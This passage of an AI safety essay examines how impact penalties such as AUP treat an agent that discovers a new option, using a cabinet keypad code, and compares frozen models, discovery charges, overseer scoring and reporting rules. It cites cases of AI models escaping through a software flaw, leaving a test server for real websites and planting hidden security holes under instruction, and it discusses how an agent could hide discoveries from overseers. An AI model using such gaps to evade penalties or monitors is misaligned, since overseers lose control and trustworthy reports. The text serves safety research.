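| World first | 0.0009 | 8.9991 |
| Model first | 9 | 0 |
| Average of the two | about 4.5 | about 4.5 |

Almost the whole gain falls on whichever comes second. Economists run into the same problem when they divide a result among its causes. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, note that the parts often depend on the order in which one removes the inputs. Their remedy builds on the Shapley value, which MathWorld's *Shapley Value* describes as an input's expected marginal contribution over all possible orders. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the arm's share is

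½ [V(w′, m) − V(w, m)] + ½ [V(w′, m′) − V(w, m′)]

This comes to about 4.5, and so does the code's share.

The average closes a loophole. If designers charged only for changes in the world and calculated each charge as the change happened, the charge for the arm would be 0.0009 if the agent got it before learning the code, and 9 if the agent learned the code first. An agent that could choose the order would get the arm first. Under the average, the charge for the arm would be 4.5 in either order. But if the arm came first, the agent would incur nearly all of that charge when it learned the code, so a discovery would still trigger a charge under a rule meant to exempt discoveries.

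The average also depends on what counts as one input. If each of the code's four digits is a separate input, the arm's share falls to 2 and the code's rises to 7. And the average is the same whether the agent needs both changes or only one. Suppose the agent already has an arm, and a technician removes the lock in the same month that the agent learns the code. Either change alone would be enough to open the cabinet, so whichever comes first produces the whole gain, but the average is still 4.5 each.

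None of this settles whether the designers should charge for a pure discovery. When the agent finds the code under a mug, the world stays the same, so the whole gain of 9 comes from knowledge in either order.

### Five rules for the keypad

Suppose the agent has an arm, unexpectedly finds the code under the mug and later enters it. The table compares standard AUP with five other rules in this case, omitting λ and the scale.

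| Rule | Whose model measures power | Charge for finding the code | Charge for entering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AUP | The agent's current model | 0 | 0.9 |
| Designers' model | The designers' | 0 | 0.9 |
| Frozen model | An earlier model of the agent's | 0 | less than 0.0001 |
| Charge at discovery | The agent's models before and after | about 9 | 0.9 |
| Charge at first use | The agent's current model for the action, its old plans for what follows | 0 | about 9 |
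| Report | None, because a person decides | 0 | 0, with permission |

These figures follow from the definitions, not from experiments. Researchers have tested penalties that resemble the designers' model and the frozen model, but not to find out how those penalties treat discoveries. The charge at discovery and the charge at first use are constructions based on AUP's formula. The reporting rule is a procedure, and the evidence on it comes from studies of whether AI systems ask people questions.

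### Using the designers' model

If designers measure power with their own model, the agent counts as able to open the cabinet as soon as it has an arm, even if the designers don't know the code. The agent is then charged for getting the arm instead of for learning the code. An agent that doesn't know the code and asks a departing technician for an arm would be charged 8.1, compared with 0.0008 if power were measured with the agent's own model.

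The rule fails when there are options the designers don't know about either. OpenAI's models, for example, used a software flaw to escape. If the designers' model had not included that flaw, it would have assigned the escape route a value of zero, both when the AI models found it and when they used it.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* reports experiments with a mixed version. The researchers used a perfect model to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing, but used the moves the agent had made to estimate which states it could reach. At first, every state counted as unreachable from every other. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes, which is plenty in a tiny grid but not at a keypad. An agent that entered one random code per episode would have a 37% chance of never entering the right one, in which case the open cabinet would still count as unreachable.

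A more recent method takes the measurement away from the agent altogether. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of AUP's penalty but replace the agent's Q-values with scores from separate overseers, which can be weaker AI models:

Penalty(s, a) = sum over overseers i of |scoreᵢ(s, a) − scoreᵢ(s, cautious default)|

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems. Half the time, it had instructions to hide a security hole in the most thorough fix. Ten overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after seeing it and four random files from the project. The default was the fix that took the least work.

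| Rule for choosing a fix | Chosen fixes with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Overseers, with a target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |

The overseers met their target, but the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would have by always choosing the default.

The method sets the strictness λ by trial and error. With a target failure rate of 5%, each failure in this experiment raised λ by 0.285 and each success lowered it by 0.015, so it took 19 successes to undo one failure. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this works less well for extremely rare catastrophes. If a cabinet holds a virus and the agent gets only one attempt, there are no earlier failures to learn from.

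Such overseers score actions, so they would not penalize an agent for learning the code. Whether they would penalize it for entering the code would depend on what they knew. To an overseer that doesn't know the code, entering 7351 looks the same as entering 2204.

### Freezing an earlier model

Designers could instead copy the agent's model when they deploy it and calculate every later penalty from the copy. In the copy, 7351 remains one code among 10,000. Entering it is worth 0.0009 and doing nothing is worth 0.00081, so the penalty for opening the cabinet is less than 0.0001, however sure the agent is of the code. The agent can't reduce its penalties by changing its beliefs, but it also incurs almost no penalty for using anything it learns after deployment.

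The frozen model can miss acquisitions too. If it doesn't include the arm that a technician fits a year later, it will assign the arm no value. It also misses harms the agent learns about later. If the agent finds out that a cleaning fluid ruins wooden floors, the penalty for using the fluid stays the same.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, froze part of an agent in this way. They used SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the agent earns rewards for building or removing some patterns of cells and is supposed to leave green patterns alone. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to summarize what the agent saw as a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning the Q-values for that reward. They then fixed this second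 network and trained the agent with the penalty for another 3.9 million steps, so nothing the agent learned in that stage could change the Q-values behind its penalty.

The penalty still worked, though unevenly. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent had 39% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty and earned 111% of its reward. In a task of removing red cells, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve at once. If so, a frozen network can detect the damage even if the agent later finds new ways to cause it. That works when the harmful act itself is familiar, as destroying a cell is in SafeLife, but entering 7351 looks the same as entering any other code until the door opens.

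### Charging at the moment of discovery

To penalize the discovery itself, designers could base the penalty on the difference between the agent's estimates of its attainable utility just before and just after each observation. When the agent turns over the mug, its estimate rises from 0.0009 to 9, so the penalty is about 9.

A charge at discovery fills a gap in AUP. AUP charges only about 0.08 for reading the vanishing note, which has a 1% chance of containing the code. The charge at discovery would add about 8.9 if the code was there.

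The rule charges the agent only when its estimate rises. If the designers also refunded the agent whenever its estimate fell, the charges and refunds would roughly cancel on average, because of conservation of expected evidence, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the note. Without refunds, the agent should expect some charge on average whenever an observation might reveal an option, which gives it a reason not to look. The rule also charges for mistakes, so an agent wrongly convinced that the code is 1234 is charged about 9 and gets no refund when it jams the lock.

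Designers could measure the rise in empowerment instead of attainable utility, but they would face the problems that Amodei and colleagues found with penalizing empowerment.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah objected to AUP on the grounds that a perfect predictor never revises its estimates. The same objection applies to any penalty on increases in estimated power. Such a penalty would penalize a perfect predictor only for the growth that comes from discounting.

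The alternative is to measure power relative to "dumber" beliefs, such as what the agent could attain after some steps of doing nothing. Shah objected that this makes little use of what the agent understands, so he expected the effect to vary a lot between environments.

In the keypad example, the penalty can change even though the agent's knowledge of the code stays the same. Suppose the agent knows the code, and the penalty compares entering it now with waiting and then acting well. The penalty is 0.9 if the wait is one step and about 5.9 if it is ten, because waiting ten steps reduces the value of the open cabinet from 9 to 3.1. If the owner is going to change the code during those ten steps, the penalty is about 9.

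A frozen model is weaker because it lacks facts rather than because it acts late, but Shah's complaint applies to it too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reach a similar conclusion about limiting an agent's predictions. An agent that can predict its effects on the world in detail may incur penalties for almost everything it does. Limiting its predictions would reduce those penalties, but the agent needs the same predictions to avoid side effects. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a very capable agent needs an equally intelligent penalty.

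Shah was more critical of Turner's 2020 version, which drops the auxiliary goals and penalizes an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. He thought it amounted to "optimize for R, but don't optimize for long-term R", where R is the agent's reward. He preferred two similar but simpler methods. In quantilization, the agent picks from the top fraction of its actions instead of always taking the best one, and in satisficing, it accepts a result that is good enough.

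Turner gave the example of a factory owner who tells a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threatens to fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that this makes sense only because the owner lists what is forbidden. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or work out that a different source of steel would mean fewer defects. He was unsure whether any of these counted as increasing capacity. The steel is a discovery if the factory could have bought it all along. Turner agreed that the questions were good and still felt the idea had some merit, but left it for later.

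The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna gave an example in which the 2020 version penalizes learning but not a disaster. Suppose an agent's job is to design new viruses in a laboratory. The 2020 version would penalize it for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at the job, but not for accidentally letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, if the pandemic didn't help it design viruses. Turner accepted that Shah and others had made good arguments against the equations as they stood, but was still slightly more optimistic about this approach for superintelligent agents, because such agents could find ways around a penalty based on random auxiliary goals.

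### Charging at first use

Standard AUP penalizes an agent only slightly for using a code it already knows, because the baseline includes that option. Designers would have to exclude the new option from the baseline if they wanted to let the agent learn without penalty but penalize it fully for using what it had learned.

The obvious formula for the penalty doesn't work because it penalizes the agent repeatedly for the same discovery. It compares the value of an action under the agent's current model with the value of doing nothing under its old model. Once the agent knows the code, washing the mug is worth 8.1, because the agent could enter the code next. Doing nothing was worth 0.0008 under the old model. The agent would therefore receive a penalty of about 8.1 for washing the mug, and about the same penalty at every later step until it opened the cabinet or jammed the lock.

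The designers can avoid this by using the current model only to predict the immediate result of each action, then assuming the agent goes back to its old plans. Entering 7351 leaves the cabinet open, which is worth 9 whatever the agent does afterwards. Washing the mug and doing nothing are both worth 0.0008, since the old plans include only a guess at the code. The penalty is therefore about 9 for entering the code and zero for washing the mug.

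The size of the charge depends on when the designers recorded the old plans. The charge for entering the code is 0.9 if the agent learned it the day before, and 9 if it learned it the day after. The charge also doesn't prevent the agent from opening the cabinet, so an agent with enough to gain will still open it. If someone steals the code from the agent's memory, there is no charge, because the agent has not used the code.

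Emergencies are harder still. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not always safe, since a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver stops acting. Suppose an agent is driving a van when the brakes fail, and it discovers that a dashboard switch engages a spare set. Flipping the switch would prevent a crash and so preserve nearly everything the agent could do afterward. The charge for flipping it would therefore be very large, just when the designers would most want the agent to do so.

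Measuring power from what agents do may help designers notice when an agent first uses an option. Song and colleagues applied their empowerment estimates to agents browsing copies of real websites. On the Reddit tasks, the estimate for Qwen2.5-32B was about as high as those for two other models, although it did badly at the tasks. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test server and gone to external sites such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say this artificially inflated the estimate, which is fair if the aim is to measure skill at the tasks. If the aim is to monitor power, a high estimate for an agent that has found a way onto the real internet seems closer to a success for the measure. However, the estimates also rose when weak models produced a variety of error messages, so a designer could use a high estimate to decide what to investigate, but not to set the charge.

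Other researchers control what an agent can use with permissions instead of charges. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions Progent, a guard that gives each of an agent's tool calls only the privileges it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. A guard that forbade keypad entries would keep the cabinet shut no matter how the agent had learned the code. If it forbade everything not explicitly allowed, the designers wouldn't have to foresee the keypad, but the agent couldn't use harmless discoveries until somebody approved them.

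### Charging nothing and requiring a report

Designers could also choose not to penalize a discovery but require the agent to report it and wait for a person to decide what to do. An agent that found the code under the mug would tell the owner, who could change the code, move the cabinet's contents or give the agent permission to open it. Designers who combined this rule with standard AUP would have to exempt reports from the penalty, because the penalty can otherwise discourage reporting.

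Lindner and colleagues describe a system by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that asks a human overseer which features of its environment it may change, and chooses the most informative questions. For the cabinet, it might ask whether it may change the door from shut to open. As *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* notes, this approach relies on a description of the environment as a set of features. An agent that discovers something the description leaves out cannot ask about it.

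Agents may also fail to ask when they should. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested models on tasks with an ambiguous contact, which the models had not seen in training, and no version learned to ask. The paper cites earlier work that traces such guessing to the way language models learn to predict text, which teaches them to fill in missing information instead of asking for it. It also cites work suggesting that developers have to teach models to recognize vague requests by giving them examples. A small model that guesses which contact somebody meant is very different from a capable agent that finds a password, but the result suggests that designers can't assume an agent will report discoveries without training.

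The rule also relies on the agent's honesty. It could help an agent that means well but has misjudged what it is allowed to do, like Claude Opus 4.7 when it assumed that a real company was part of its exercise. It does much less against an agent that wants the virus, because that agent has a reason to keep quiet. Such an agent could also report hundreds of trivial discoveries and leave out the code. Even an honest agent has no time to ask in the van with failing brakes.

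Heitzig and Potham's 2026 objective avoids penalizing the agent's power in a different way, by rewarding the agent for the power of people, combined fairly across the population and over time. They argue that behavior such as accepting correction and following norms would result from this objective, so designers would not have to add it separately. The agent would not be penalized for finding the code. It would presumably tell the owner if that left people able to do more, and keep the code from somebody who would release the virus. It would have to predict what people would do with the code, and a wrong prediction could lead to the wrong choice in either case.
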